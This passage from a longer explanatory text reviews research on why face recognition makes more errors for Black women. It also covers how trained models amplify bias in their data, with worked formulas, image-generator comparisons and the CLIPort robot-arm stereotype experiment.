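### Hair, make-up and how much of the face shows

Long hair often covers the ears and the sides of the face. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used software to mark which part of each MORPH photo showed a face. The face filled 25% to 45% of the photo for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. The researchers then blacked out the edges of every photo and paired each woman's photo with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face.

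This left 12,383 photos of Black women and as many of Black men. In these matched sets, Black women had about as many missed matches as Black men, or slightly fewer, and the same was true of white women and men. The researchers had not changed the software, and ArcFace's training data still contained far fewer women than men, so hair and face shape explain most of the gap in missed matches in these mugshots. Make-up also plays a part, as balancing its use further reduced white women's missed matches, but the researchers did not repeat this step for Black women.

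Women still had more false positives than men when the same area of face was visible. Albiero and colleagues suggested that women's faces are inherently more alike than men's. To test this, they grouped people by the distance between their embeddings. Women formed groups at shorter distances than men did, and the difference was largest among Black people.

This test can't show that the faces themselves are more alike, because the software computes the distances. A network that is bad at telling Black women apart will place them close together however different they look. The pattern also depended on the network. Among Asian people, it slightly reversed with a network trained on equal numbers of women and men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes later experiments that matched women and men on the width, height or proportions of their faces. None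 of these matches narrowed the gap in false positives.

Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, proposed a different explanation, that beards and baldness make men look more different from one another. They removed photos of bald or bearded people and matched the rest on how much of the picture was hair. With the ArcFace matcher, Black women's average similarity score for pairs of strangers went from about 0.51 standard deviations above Black men's to 0.13 above, a 75% reduction in the difference. With a second matcher, the reduction was 79%.

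A 75% smaller difference in average scores does not mean 75% fewer false positives. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the men's average. If the averages differ by 0.51 standard deviations, women get about eight times as many false positives as men. Reducing the difference to 0.13 standard deviations lowers that ratio to about 1.7, which is still a large improvement.

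But much of it may come from making the comparison harder for men. Removing bearded men takes away a feature that helped the software tell men apart, but doesn't make women any easier to distinguish. The matched set was also small, with 2,127 photos each of Black women and Black men. The software that looked for beards was poor at recognising clean-shaven Black men, getting only 32 out of 100 right in a check. Hairstyles are therefore a plausible reason for much of the gap between Black men and Black women, but they can't explain why ArcFace made about nine times as many false positives for Black women as for white women in well-exposed photos.

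### Changing how the network learns

Some researchers change the network or its training instead of the photos. They may search automatically through many network designs for one with smaller gaps, or add a penalty during training. *Consistent Instance False Positive Improves Fairness in Face Recognition* (2021) uses a penalty meant to even out false positives between people.

Bultygov and colleagues report the effect of this penalty on networks trained on BUPT-Balancedface. Average accuracy across four racial groups rose from 95.7% to 96.5%, and the standard deviation between the groups fell from 0.63 to 0.49 percentage points. With a larger network, accuracy rose from 96.2% to 96.8% and the standard deviation fell from 0.85 to 0.71. In this comparison, the penalty reduced the gap without lowering average accuracy, but did not remove it.

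Four networks that had trained on much larger, unbalanced collections were all more accurate, averaging 97.6% to 98.9%. Only the most accurate one, with a standard deviation of 0.34, had a smaller gap than both networks with the penalty. The other three had standard deviations between 0.53 and 0.67. A large collection thus improved accuracy more reliably than it narrowed the gap. The smallest gap is also partly due to high accuracy, because groups can't differ by much when all of them are close to 100%.

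Accuracy can also hide the shift in scores that causes unequal false positives. Bultygov and colleagues compared two networks, one with more equal accuracy across groups than the other. Relative to white strangers, that network gave strangers from every non-white group higher scores than the other network did. With the same threshold for everyone, the network with more equal accuracy could therefore produce the larger gap in false positives.

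Artificial faces could fill gaps in the training data without new photographs. *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023) tries to produce a balanced set with a biased image generator. Bultygov and colleagues mention another method that trains a network further on artificial faces and changes only the parts most responsible for bias. This helped the worst-off group with little loss of accuracy. However, a generator trained on few images of Black women may produce faces that are too similar to one another. Adding them would increase the number of Black women's faces in the training set but not provide the variety the network needs.

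Few of these methods come with results for Black women. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), one of the newest, evaluates fairness across ethnic groups and leaves other traits for future work. One of the photo collections it uses, Balanced Faces in the Wild, would allow separate results for Black women, since it has 200 people in each of eight groups defined by race and sex.

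### Adjusting the threshold or the score

A simpler remedy is to keep the network and set a different threshold for each group. In the invented example of groups A and B, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 for group B alone would make the two groups' false positive rates equal. But the system would miss more than four times as many matches in group B as before, while the number missed in group A would stay the same.

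Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the system is used. In a police search, fewer Black women would be falsely accused, but the police would miss more Black women who are suspects. At a passport gate, the same change would send more Black women to the staffed desk.

The system also has to assign each person to a group. If it estimates race and sex from the photo, a wrong estimate leads to the wrong threshold, and estimates are likely to be least reliable for the blurred pictures that already cause the most trouble. One method instead sorts faces into clusters of similar embeddings, without naming the groups, and gives each cluster its own threshold.

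Bultygov and colleagues adjust the similarity score instead. Their method compares each face with a reference set of 54,000 people and finds the 128 nearest. If those 128 are tightly packed, the face is in a crowded part of the network's map of faces, where strangers easily get high similarity scores, so the method gives a pair of faces there a lower score than an equally similar pair in a sparse part. This reduced the ratio of African to white false positives from about 6 to about 1.4 without lowering accuracy or retraining the network.

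The method does not need race labels for the people it compares, but the researchers used software that guesses race and gender to build the reference set. They wanted equal numbers of women and men from four racial groups, and the software's mistakes could leave the set unbalanced. The result is promising because the method corrects the crowding that causes false positives, whatever caused the crowding. But the ratio is for African women and men together, and two of the four researchers work for VisionLabs, which sells face recognition. An independent test with separate results for Black women would be more convincing.

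### What vendors have managed

The Federation of American Scientists tracked successive versions of commercial facial recognition software from eight companies, all of which had software among the 20 most accurate systems in NIST's March 2025 results. Only three of the companies narrowed their gaps by region, sex and age.

These trends describe ratios of false positives. At companies where the ratios did not improve, the difference between groups often still shrank because errors became rarer for everyone. The Federation also measured how consistently each ratio rose or fell over time, not by how much, so a steady improvement could be small.

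Three companies out of eight are enough to show that gaps can be narrower without sacrificing leading accuracy. We can't tell which remedy worked, because companies rarely disclose their training data or methods. Brendan Klare, who put the racial gap at about 1.5-fold in practice, told the Federation that NIST's results had helped his company find and reduce gaps between racial groups. This suggests that measurement helps, at least when a company acts on it, but SenseTime also had NIST's results and its gaps widened.

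### Test photos taken with consent

To find a cause, researchers need test photos with reliable information about the people shown and the conditions in which the photos were taken. Many older collections contain photos taken from the internet without the subjects' permission. Xiang and colleagues reviewed 27 collections used to test fairness and found that the makers of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them.

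The face-detection results in which bald heads made men harder to find came from Xiang and colleagues' own collection, Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). Participants agreed to the use of their pictures for testing AI, and they can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Their median pay was twelve times the local minimum wage. About 45% of the pictures come from Africa, compared with 3% or less in five other collections that the team examined.

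FHIBE records lighting, hairstyle, camera model and skin tone, as well as each person's self-reported ancestry and pronouns, so testers can check whether an apparent racial gap comes from differences in lighting or hair. Xiang and colleagues used this kind of analysis to report lower accuracy for older people, which they describe as previously undocumented.

The FHIBE image collection is too small to measure rare false matches within narrow groups. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and half have nine pictures or fewer. Even 200 women from one group would give only 19,900 pairs of different women, far too few to measure an error that occurs once in 100,000 comparisons. FHIBE can help explain errors that are fairly common, but measuring rare false matches still requires something like NIST's millions of government photos, whose subjects did not agree to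 take part.

### How the causes combine for Black women

The evidence is strongest that unbalanced training data can create a racial gap, that poorly exposed photos increase errors, and that hair over the face causes women's extra missed matches in mugshots. The evidence is much weaker that dark skin itself causes false positives or that women's faces are inherently harder to tell apart. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap in current commercial software comes from its training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

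The causes may combine to affect Black women more than their separate effects would predict. On well-exposed photos, ArcFace produced 3.7 times as many false positives for white women as for white men, and 3.9 times as many for Black men. If the effects of race and sex simply multiplied, Black women would have about 15 times as many as white men, but they had 34 times as many. Training data with few Black people and fewer women than men may include very few Black women, which would produce this kind of excess, but nobody has tested that explanation by changing only the number of Black women in the data.

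On the same photos, the commercial matcher gave Black women a rate 2.7 times that of white men and half that of white women, so most of the 34-fold gap must come from ArcFace or its training rather than from the women's faces, hair or lighting. The commercial developer may have trained its product on similar mugshots, in which case its advantage might not carry over to other photos.

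## How a trained model enlarges the bias in its data

Besides making unequal errors, a model can amplify the bias in its training data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a model that labels photos with an activity and the people and objects involved. Women were about two thirds of the people cooking in the training photos, but 84% of the people the model labelled as cooking in new photos.

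Most research on bias amplification has compared women with men or used artificial groups, such as digits printed in red and green. It helps explain how a model could strengthen a stereotype about Black women, but it does not measure amplification for them.

### Putting a number on the cooking example

Zhao and colleagues' measure starts with a bias score, the share of an activity's photos that show a particular group:

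b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of photos that show both activity *o* and group *g*, and the denominator is the total for that activity across all groups. For cooking, women's score in the training photos was 0.66, which leaves 0.34 for men. An even split between the two groups would give each a score of 1/2. Women's score is higher than that, so cooking counts as linked to women under this measure.

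The next step calculates the same score, now written b̂, from the labels that the model gives to new photos. For women and cooking it was 0.84, so the amplification was 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The average over all activities is:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ |O|) × Σ [b̂(o, g) − b(o, g)]

|O| is the number of activities, and the sum includes only pairs whose training score is above an even split. If the only other activity were driving, and men's score rose from 0.80 to 0.85, the mean would be (0.18 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.115.

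The paper's abstract gives the cooking result as a rise from 33% to 68%. These figures are the gaps between women's share and men's, roughly 67 minus 33 and 84 minus 16, though readers can easily mistake them for women's share.

Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities the mean amplification was 5.0 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The mean rose to 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already made up at least 70% of the people. For example, men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training photos and 100% in the model's labels. In a second test, on 66 kinds of object in the photo collection COCO, the mean amplification was 3.6 points.

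### Base rates and direction

COCO contains about two and a half times as many men as women, and this misleads the measure. Men were 56% of the people in photos with an oven, so the measure treats ovens as linked to men. But men were 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens were in fact linked to women. The model then strengthened that link by reporting men in fewer of the oven photos, and Zhao and colleagues' measure recorded this as a reduction in bias. *Directional Bias Amplification* proposes a measure that corrects the fault:

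BiasAmp = 1 ÷ (|A| × |T|) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

|A| is the number of groups and |T| the number of labels, and the sum covers every pair of a group *a* and a label *t*. The switch *y* is 1 if the group and the label occur together in the data more often than chance would produce, that is, if P(a and t) is greater than P(a) × P(t). Otherwise *y* is 0. Δ is the change from the data to the model's predictions. The formula reverses the sign of Δ when *y* is 0, so a positive result means that the model has strengthened the existing pattern, whichever way it ran.

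There are two versions of Δ, and the measure reports them separately:

- **Group to label:** Δ = P(model predicts t, given a) − P(t, given a). This captures a person's group influencing the label.
- **Label to group:** Δ = P(model predicts a, given t) − P(a, given t). This captures the label influencing the model's guess about the person's group.

In a hypothetical dataset, 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women are pictured with an oven. Men are 60% of the people with ovens, but a third of men have one, compared with two thirds of women. If a model predicts an oven for every woman and for no man, men's share of the people labelled with ovens falls from 60% to zero, so the older measure gives −0.6, a large reduction in bias. In the directional measure, Δ is +1/3 for women and −1/3 for men. Since *y* is 1 for women and 0 for men, the result is (1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 1/3, a large amplification.

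Direction matters because two models can get the same score on the older measure for different reasons. In an invented test of 100 women and 100 men, 60 women and 30 men are cooking.

| | People reported as cooking | Women's share | Group to label | Label to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 women, 30 men | 67% | – | – |
| Model that misses 15 men's cooking | 60 women, 15 men | 80% | 0.075 | 0 |
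| Model that calls 12 cooking men women | 72 women, 18 men | 80% | 0 | 0.133 |

The developer of the first model has to improve how it recognises cooking, while the developer of the second could simply stop it from guessing gender.

Something like the second case occurred in COCO. Zhao and colleagues had reported that the model strengthened the link between men and keyboards, raising men's share from 70% to 83%. The directional measure showed that the model reported keyboards too rarely in photos of men. The amplification came instead from its guesses about gender. It labelled 78% of the people in keyboard photos as men, when 70% were.

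The groups in the formula can also be intersectional, so a tester could check whether a model links Black women to a label more strongly than its data did.

### Why the likeliest answer exaggerates a tendency

Suppose a blurred photo shows someone cooking but gives no clue to the person's sex. If 67% of cooks in the training data are women, a model that always predicts "woman" will be right 67% of the time. A model that predicts "woman" at random in 67% of cases would reproduce the training pattern, but it would be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Training rewards accuracy, so it favours the first model, which raises the share of cooks labelled as women from 67% to 100% in photos like this.

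Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out the size of this effect for a simple case with two possible answers, where the evidence for each follows a bell curve with the same spread. They define amplification as the share of cases in which the model gives an answer minus the share in which that answer is true. The most accurate possible model gives the commoner answer in this share of cases:

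1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ D

Here *p* is the true share of the more common answer, *D* is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z. If the more common answer is true 75% of the time and the curves are two standard deviations apart, the model gives that answer about 79% of the time, an amplification of 4 percentage points. If the evidence is weaker and the curves are only half a standard deviation apart, the model gives it about 99% of the time, an amplification of 24 points.

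A developer can't remove this kind of amplification without making the model less accurate, unless they give it better evidence, such as sharper photos. The loss of accuracy may be worth accepting where a stereotyped mistake does more harm than an ordinary one.

### Many weak clues

Leino and colleagues found amplification in models trained on data where the two answers were equally common, a case in which the formula gives none. They created artificial examples with one strong clue for each answer and many weak clues that all pointed to the same answer. With few training examples, the usual training method gave the weak clues too much weight. Each error was small, but all of them favoured the same answer. In one test with 1,000 weak clues, the model gave that answer 24 percentage points too often.

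The effect shrank as the number of training examples grew, so it could matter more for groups with few photos in the training data. However, Leino and colleagues measured how often a model gave each answer, not how it treated different groups of people.

They also describe an earlier study of a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Black and white people appeared in nearly equal numbers of ImageNet's basketball pictures. But of the pictures that the model labelled "basketball", 78% contained Black people and 44% contained white people (some contained both). Of the basketball pictures it mislabelled, 90% contained white people and 20% contained Black people. The model seems to have used race as a clue to the sport, even though the two groups were almost equally represented in the basketball pictures.

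### When the group is easier to see than the label

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* tested such shortcuts under controlled conditions. Hall and colleagues took standard collections of small pictures of things such as clothes, animals and vehicles, and randomly assigned each category to a "positive" or "negative" class. They then created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. In one experiment, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. A network could get 80% right by checking only whether a picture was inverted, which is much easier than recognising what it shows.

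Early in training, the network did roughly that. It quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern but was very inaccurate on those that did not, so amplification was high. Later it learned more about the objects themselves, and amplification fell before rising slightly at the end. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the network had to recognise inversion and the objects determined the group, the network weakened the bias early on instead of amplifying it.

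In another experiment, the researchers blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. The network weakened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was clearly more visible than the class picture.

This suggests that models are most likely to amplify a bias when a label is hard to judge and the person's group is easy to see. Skin colour and sex are often easier to see in a photo than what a person is doing. A portrait contains no valid evidence for a label such as "criminal", so a model can only use whatever features appeared with that word in its training data.

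### Model size, training data and confidence

Hall and colleagues also varied the network's size, from 8 to 110 layers, and found that amplification was lowest at an intermediate size. A small network lacked the capacity to learn the difficult task, so it used the easy shortcut. A large one could learn both the objects and the groups, and could use the groups to become more confident in its answers.

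Beyond a certain point, adding training pictures reduced amplification, but amplification was also low when there were very few pictures. The second result seems to conflict with Leino and colleagues' finding that scarce data increases amplification. Hall and colleagues suspect that, with very few pictures, their network memorised accidental details and never learned the biased pattern, so it had nothing to amplify. The two studies also measured amplification differently, Leino's by the total share of each answer and Hall's by each answer's link with a group.

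Bias amplification was only weakly connected with overconfidence. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Among larger networks, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among small ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose. A developer therefore can't use a model's overconfidence as a substitute for measuring its bias.

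A single measurement can also mislead, because models that differ only in the random numbers used to start training can be equally accurate but amplify bias to different degrees. *Directional Bias Amplification* reports that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers gave results without any margin of error.

### Amplified error gaps

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for a different quantity, which concerns errors instead of labels. (In the robot study, "amplify" has yet another meaning, that a machine physically acts on a stereotype.) They compare the error gap between groups when one model learns from everybody with the gap when each group has its own model:

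amplification = gap with one shared model ÷ gap with separate models

Suppose two models, each trained on one group, have error rates of 4% and 6%, while a single model trained on both groups has rates of 3% and 9%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 6, so the amplification is 3. Any value above 1 means training on both groups together widened the gap.

Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for this ratio in simplified models and confirmed them in simulations. They found that the ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size and the data contains no misleading link between group and label. In one set of simulations, models with more adjustable parameters than training examples generally widened the gap, and smaller models generally narrowed it. Stopping training early brought the ratio back to about 1.

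Gwilliam and colleagues trained face-matching networks that allow a rough comparison. The accuracy gap between African and white faces was 3.6 points when each group had its own network and 9 points when one network was trained on an equal mix of the groups. But the mixed network also learned from far fewer people in each group, so the larger gap may come from having less data rather than from the mixing.

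Training one model on several groups together can also help. Subramonian and colleagues trained networks to sort red and green digits after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A network trained on both colors was about equally accurate on each, because it could apply what it learned from the red digits to the green ones.

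The formulas describe linear models, which are much simpler than a modern face matcher, and developers can't yet use the formulas to choose training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, argues that this is why work on fairness still relies on trial and error. Researchers can measure a model's bias after training, but they can't predict which changes to the data would produce the result they want.

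### Image generators and mismatched captions

Some apparent amplification comes from an unfair comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training pictures. They used 62 occupations and four short prompts, such as "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", and made 500 pictures for each combination. Their measure for each occupation is:

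amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones. These figures are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

However, the prompts never mentioned gender, while more than half of the training captions did. Captions mentioned it more often when it was unusual for the job. For example, they gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, only 10% were women, the same as in the generated pictures.

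| Training pictures used for the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All pictures whose captions name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 points |

When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, the average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is a lower bound, because many captions specified a gender. For captions that did not, the average was 2.05 points. Most of the original 12.57 points therefore came from how the comparison was made, but a little amplification remained. The researchers labeled gender with CLIP, which may have added errors.

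This changes the explanation for the bias more than it changes what users see. People do type short prompts such as "an engineer", and they still get pictures in which 10% of the engineers are women. But the remedy may be to rewrite captions so that they state gender as often for men as for women or read more like real prompts.

The program's settings also matter. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, studied generators of the same type, called diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. At each step, the program calculates one adjustment with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

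adjustment used = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A larger *w* makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. Roos and colleagues expected that a larger *w* would push pictures towards the typical example of a category, such as a male surgeon, and that adding fresh noise during generation would produce more unusual ones. In their experiments, changing the settings could strengthen or weaken the bias of the same trained model, so an amplification figure for an image generator is incomplete without the settings used.

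### Models that learn from other models

Generated pictures end up on the internet, where developers collect training data. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) examines the risk that the next model will learn an exaggerated pattern from them and exaggerate it further.

In the cooking example, how far the bias grows depends heavily on the proportion of generated pictures in the training data. The first model raised the odds that a cook was a woman from about 2 to 1 to about 5 to 1. If each later model learned only from the previous model's output and raised the odds by the same factor, women's share of the cooks would rise from 84% to 93% and then to 97%. But if the original photos still made up 90% of each new training set, women's share of the model's cooks would level off at about 85%.

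Real models may amplify a bias by a different factor, depending on their size, training and settings, and some weaken it. These figures therefore illustrate the risk but cannot be used to predict it.

People can also be part of such a loop. Hall and colleagues note that amplification may be more complicated in recommendation systems, where users' behaviour influences the system. If a site shows mostly women when someone searches for cooks, users can only click on what they see, and those clicks may become training data. Mugshot galleries may form another loop, since each arrest can add a photograph.

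Users might also take on a model's bias in their own judgements. Tests of models can't show whether this happens, so researchers would need to record people's judgements before and after they use a biased model and compare them with the judgements of people who used an unbiased one.

### Several traits at once

Measuring bias separately by race and by sex can miss amplification that affects Black women. In this invented example, a model labels photos of people as "cleaning".

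| | Correct labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40 | 50 |
| Black men | 20 | 10 |
| White women | 20 | 10 |
| White men | 40 | 50 |

Black people make up half of those cleaning in both columns, and so do women, so the model has not amplified any bias when measured by race alone or sex alone. But Black women's share has risen from 33% to 42%.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, describe an existing measure that avoids this by checking every combination of traits against every label. They found that such measures become unreliable when some combinations are much rarer than others, or when the test photos have a different mix of people from the training photos. They propose a version calculated on the test photos, which is meant to separate the bias the model adds from the effect of these differences. But it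 can't solve the problem of small numbers. If a collection has only five photos of Black women cleaning, changing one label moves the result by 20%.

Another approach tests whether all of the model's labels together reveal a person's group. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses a second program to predict each person's gender from the labels alone. If it predicts gender better from the model's labels than from the correct ones, the model has added information about gender. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first add random mistakes to the correct labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's.

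This method can detect indirect clues. Even if a collection shows equal numbers of women and men cooking, it might show the women more often in home kitchens and the men in restaurants. A model could then link women to any label that goes with a home kitchen.

### Reducing amplification and what it costs

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the model's answers without retraining it. Their method requires that men's and women's shares of each activity stay within 5 percentage points of their shares in the training data. If the model labels too many of the people cooking as women, the method slightly lowers the score for that combination in every photo, has the model choose its labels again, and repeats this up to 100 times.

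On new photos, this cut average amplification by about 40% for activities and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 24.14% to 24.01% for activities and from 45.40% to 45.38% for objects. But women were still 80% of the people the model reported as cooking, down from 84%. The method also needs a large batch of photos to calculate the shares, so it doesn't suit a program that has to label one photo at a time.

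In one case, adjusting a cut-off worked better than the original remedy. The COCO model had labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the proportion was right, and amplification on Zhao and colleagues' measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. With the original remedy, it was 0.021. Because the measure is an average, the model could still have amplified bias considerably for some objects if it reduced the bias for others.

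Reducing bias in one direction can increase it in the other. When Wang and Russakovsky completely covered the people in the photos, a person's sex had less influence on the object labels, and the group-to-label score fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051. But the model then relied more on the objects to guess the person's sex, and the label-to-group score rose from 0.0267 to 0.0491. They point out that this second bias disappears if the model does not guess sex.

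Dehdashtian and colleagues stress that information about race and sex is spread through a photo's pixels and mixed with what the model needs for its task. A developer can't delete it like a column from a table, so several methods try to remove it from the network's internal calculations.

Leino and colleagues removed the weak clues that training had overweighted. In a network that predicted whether people had rated a celebrity's face as attractive, this cut the excess of one answer from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. The method barely helped on some other data, such as an artificial test with 1,000 weak clues, where the excess fell only from 24.1 points to 23.6.

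Dwivedi and colleagues deal with several shortcuts at once, because suppressing one can make a model rely more on another. Their network first learns to recognise each known shortcut separately, and a second round of training then penalises it for using them. In one test, it had to classify a celebrity's gender without relying on lipstick or heavy make-up. They report that the method halved bias amplification across several traits and raised accuracy for the worst-off group by up to 8%. But it requires developers to know the shortcuts in advance and have training photos labelled for each one.

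Suppressing a suspected shortcut can also backfire. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that finds such shortcuts without group labels and then suppresses them. On a dataset of coloured digits, the method did not consistently improve results, and in some versions it lowered accuracy for the worst-off group.

Careful tuning takes fewer resources, but it also involves a trade-off. Hall and colleagues varied a setting called weight decay, which discourages large numbers in a network's calculations. The value that amplified bias least was nearly three times the value that gave the highest accuracy. Tuning for low amplification also requires a group label for each test photo.

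### Zero amplification can still be unfair

A model with no bias amplification reproduces the pattern in its data. If women are 67% of the cooks in both the training photos and the model's answers, the model gets a perfect amplification score of zero, even if the photographers chose women because of a stereotype. Hall and colleagues give the example of data in which an advantaged group receives a good outcome more often than a disadvantaged one, a difference the model has to preserve to score zero.

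The score also depends on what the tester treats as the correct pattern. Wang and Russakovsky tested how a language model that fills in missing words matched pronouns to occupations. When they compared the model's answers with an equal split between "he" and "she", its label-to-group amplification was 0.137. When they compared the same answers with US employment figures, it was −0.125, which would mean that the model had reduced the bias.

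A model can also have zero amplification and still be less accurate for one group than another. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of software that marks the work of students learning English, defines amplification as the difference between groups in the model's predictions minus the difference in the data, and breaks this down into types of error. A model changes a group's share of a label only if it wrongly adds the label more often than it wrongly leaves it out, or the reverse. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, they cancel out and the group's share stays the same, however many mistakes the model makes.

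Suppose a test includes 100 white men and 100 Black women, and 50 people in each group are smiling. A model mislabels two smiling and two unsmiling white men, and 20 smiling and 20 unsmiling Black women. It labels 50 people in each group as smiling, so amplification is zero, but its error rate is 4% for white men and 40% for Black women.

COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, shows a similar pattern. Wang and Russakovsky compared its predictions for two racial groups and found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off. Yet among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated one group as high risk much more often than the other at every realistic cut-off. The data for such tools usually comes from arrest records, so a model that matches the data perfectly also reproduces any bias in whom the police chose to arrest.

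## Robots that act on biased vision and language models

The models described so far return a label, a score or a picture, which a person can check or ignore. A robot can turn the same kind of output directly into movement. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm, guided partly by CLIP, packed blocks with people's faces on them into a box. The arm packed the blocks showing Black women least often. The experiment became well known, but press reports got several of its results wrong.

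### How a command becomes a grasp

A program called *CLIPort* (2021) controlled the arm. Its inputs are an overhead image of the workspace, with colour and depth, and a typed command such as "pack the yellow block in the brown box". It outputs where the arm should grasp an object and where it should release it.

Two networks process the picture side by side. The spatial network starts untrained and uses demonstrations to learn where objects can be picked up and put down. The semantic network contains CLIP, which the developers left unchanged. CLIP reduces the colour picture to a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, and the program combines this grid with CLIP's numbers for the command. Further layers enlarge the result to the size of the original picture, adding detail from the spatial network.

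The program scores every point in the picture as a place to grasp, and the arm goes to the point with the highest score. The program then compares the patch around that point with the rest of the workspace to choose where to put the object. If training has worked, the words "yellow block" raise the scores of points on the yellow block.

If the command is "pack the doctor block" and both blocks show ordinary portraits, nothing in the picture shows which person is a doctor. But some point on the map always has the highest score, just as CLIP always gives one of the listed phrases the highest percentage. A slight difference in how the program combines each face with the word "doctor" can therefore determine which block the arm picks up.

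### Two blocks and 62 commands

The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects agreed to let researchers use their pictures. Hundt and colleagues replaced the white background of each portrait with a random colour and put copies of one portrait on every side of a block. Birhane and colleagues later used the same 597 portraits to test CLIP's labels.

Each trial began with two blocks at random positions, showing people from two different groups. The arm could act up to three times, so it could pack both blocks, one or neither. The eight groups make 28 possible pairs, and the researchers used 62 commands. These named races, genders, colours, religions, jobs and qualities such as "good" and "ugly", and some used slurs. The researchers ran 1.3 million trials, an average of about 750 for each combination of pair and command.

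The table shows how often the arm packed each group's blocks, averaged over all the commands.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Latina or Latino | 40.8% | 48.6% |
| Asian | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| White | 44.5% | 49.0% |

The paper's text rounds the averages to 40% for women and 50% for men, which overstates a gap of about seven percentage points. The four largest gaps were between Black women and each of the four groups of men. Black women's rate was also lower than the separate effects of race and sex would suggest. Black men's rate was 2.5 points below white men's, and white women's was 4.5 points below. Adding those two gaps would put Black women at about 42%.

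Of the 28 differences between pairs of groups, all but the one between white men and Asian men were statistically significant. Each group appeared in roughly 325,000 trials, enough to make even the 0.4-point difference between Latino and white men significant, so a significant difference isn't necessarily a large one. The trials also reused the same 597 faces, so they can't show how much the rates would vary with other people's portraits. Black women's gaps of around ten points are much more likely to reappear with new faces than gaps of half a point.

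### "Person", "criminal", "doctor", "homemaker" and "janitor"

To look for particular stereotypes, Hundt and colleagues divided each group's placement rate for each command by white men's rate for that command. The table shows these ratios as percentages, so white men would score 100 in every column.

| Group | "block" only | "person" | "criminal" | "doctor" | "homemaker" | "janitor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
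| Black women | 80 | 69 | 81 | 78 | 100 | 71 |
| Latina women | 87 | 73 | 81 | 80 | 97 | 66 |
| Asian women | 92 | 76 | 103 | 83 | 93 | 76 |
| White women | 96 | 79 | 89 | 84 | 92 | 72 |
| Black men | 97 | 88 | 106 | 94 | 99 | 95 |
| Latino men | 99 | 94 | 99 | 99 | 104 | 104 |
| Asian men | 104 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 95 |

Georgia Tech's press release *Flawed AI Makes Robots Racist, Sexist* (2022) states that the robot identified Black men as "criminals" 10% more than white men, and Futurism's *Garden Variety RAIcist* repeats the figure. The paper instead reports that, with both rates scaled to white men's, the arm chose Black men's blocks about 10% more often for "criminal" than for "person".

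Scaling rates so that white men's rate equals 100 can make a falling rate look like a rising one. Suppose the arm packs white men's blocks in 50% of "person" trials and 30% of "criminal" trials, and Black men's blocks in 44% and 32%. Black men's scaled rate rises from 88 to 107, although their actual rate falls from 44% to 32%.

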